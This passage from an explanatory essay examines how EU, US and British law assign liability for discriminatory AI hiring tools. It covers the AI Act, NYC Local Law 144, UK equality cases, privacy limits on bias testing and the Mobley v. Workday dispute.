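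A deployer can become a provider without intending to. Article 25 moves the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A firm that prompts a general language model to rank CVs may well fall under the second rule. For Europe, that rule settles a question that the Workday order leaves open.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly,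 so an old hiring model could remain exempt for years. European data protection and equality law applies to all of these systems in the meantime.

### The United States

In US employment law, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt. Because of this last step, searching for less discriminatory models matters legally as well as morally. Congress has also barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race, sex or religion, which rules out one of the simplest corrections.

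Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes it as a direction to the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the theory from enforcement. A year earlier, the EEOC had supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claims like his continue. Employers face less risk of federal enforcement than before, but about the same risk of claims from applicants.

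New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but it leaves out age and disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, so the figures may mostly describe other employers' hiring.

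Evidence on compliance is poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. That doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and the investigators couldn't tell those with nothing to publish from those hiding something. When the state comptroller's auditors examined enforcement in 2025, they found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies where city officials had found one.

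Some states go further. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems. They require employers to keep related data for four years, and they make the quality of any anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that gave developers and deployers separate duties to prevent discrimination, but the legislature delayed it while reconsidering its contents, so employers there need to check which version is in force.

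### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a general rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It usually can't defend direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

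Whether a proxy discriminates directly or indirectly depends on how closely it tracks the group. In 1990 the House of Lords considered a council that gave free swimming to people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. It ruled that this was direct discrimination, whatever the council's motive, because pension age itself depended on sex. An employment gap tracks sex far more loosely, so the call-centre firm would have to justify an indirect effect.

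An organisation could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows why its system disadvantages a group. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and no one could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not the reason for it. This rule suits machine learning because claimants can often show a gap in outcomes without access to the model.

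Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for this, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. A public deployer that can't get the information it needs therefore has to test the system itself or not use it.

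The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, warns in its guidance that removing protected characteristics from a model's inputs is unlikely to be enough to prevent bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now make a wider range of significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that the people affected can learn about the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data remain more restricted. The ICO's 2026 guidance on these rules is a draft and is not binding.

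### Privacy rules and tests by group

Testing for bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European employer can compare men with women fairly easily but may struggle to compare ethnic groups.

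The AI Act as adopted in 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not do. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This exception did not cover deployers, who can see the real outcomes. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for certain bias-detection processing. A deployer should still confirm that its test qualifies before collecting any data. Britain separately allows organisations to use some sensitive data to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about the individuals concerned.

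Organisations have reason to be cautious about holding data on applicants' ethnicity and health. The data can leak or a manager can misuse it, and people who have suffered discrimination have the most reason to withhold it. But not having the data also protects the organisation. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Mobley's side asked for the group membership data behind Workday's bias evaluations, and Workday replied that "no such data exists". Workday also argued that handing over applicant data might breach privacy laws. It could still have tested for bias, for instance by inferring people's groups, but outsiders cannot judge how well.

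Organisations can't safely avoid privacy rules by guessing people's ethnicity, because an inferred ethnicity is still personal data about ethnicity. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, often without their knowledge. It considered the results too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Asking people openly protects them better and gives more reliable figures. Organisations must follow privacy law when they test for bias, but they have little excuse for using it as a reason not to test.

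### Who should be liable

The case for holding the provider liable is that it designed the system and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Applicants often can't tell which employer's settings harmed them, but they may find, as Mobley did, that the same provider screened them every time. The objection is that a provider doesn't choose a customer's cut-off or see who does well in the job. If it were liable for every use, it would have to police its customers, and it might stop selling to small ones.

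A deployer makes the decision, knows what the job requires and can stop using the system. If buying a certified product were a complete defence, deployers would have an incentive to collect certificates and ask no further questions. CDF Labor Law warns employers not to assume that outsourcing a hiring function "outsources the legal risk". But a firm with 30 staff can't inspect a model, and holding it solely liable for a faulty label would punish the party least able to find the fault.

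In the Workday dispute, each side could send the plaintiffs to the other. Making both provider and deployer answerable to the person harmed seems the better rule. They would then divide the cost according to what caused the harm, with the provider paying for a bad label and the deployer for a badly chosen cut-off. If the model learned to penalise gaps from the call-centre firm's own file, the firm should bear most of the cost, but a provider that fitted the model without asking how the firm had made its past decisions should pay part of it. Either party would risk paying for the other's mistake if it could not produce its own records, so both would have a reason to keep and share them.

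Under joint liability, a powerful provider can still write a contract that makes its customers cover whatever it has to pay. The provider then has little reason to look for faults, even though it is legally responsible for them. Legislators could limit such clauses. Until they do, a deployer should read the indemnity clause, which determines who finally pays, as carefully as the terms on testing.
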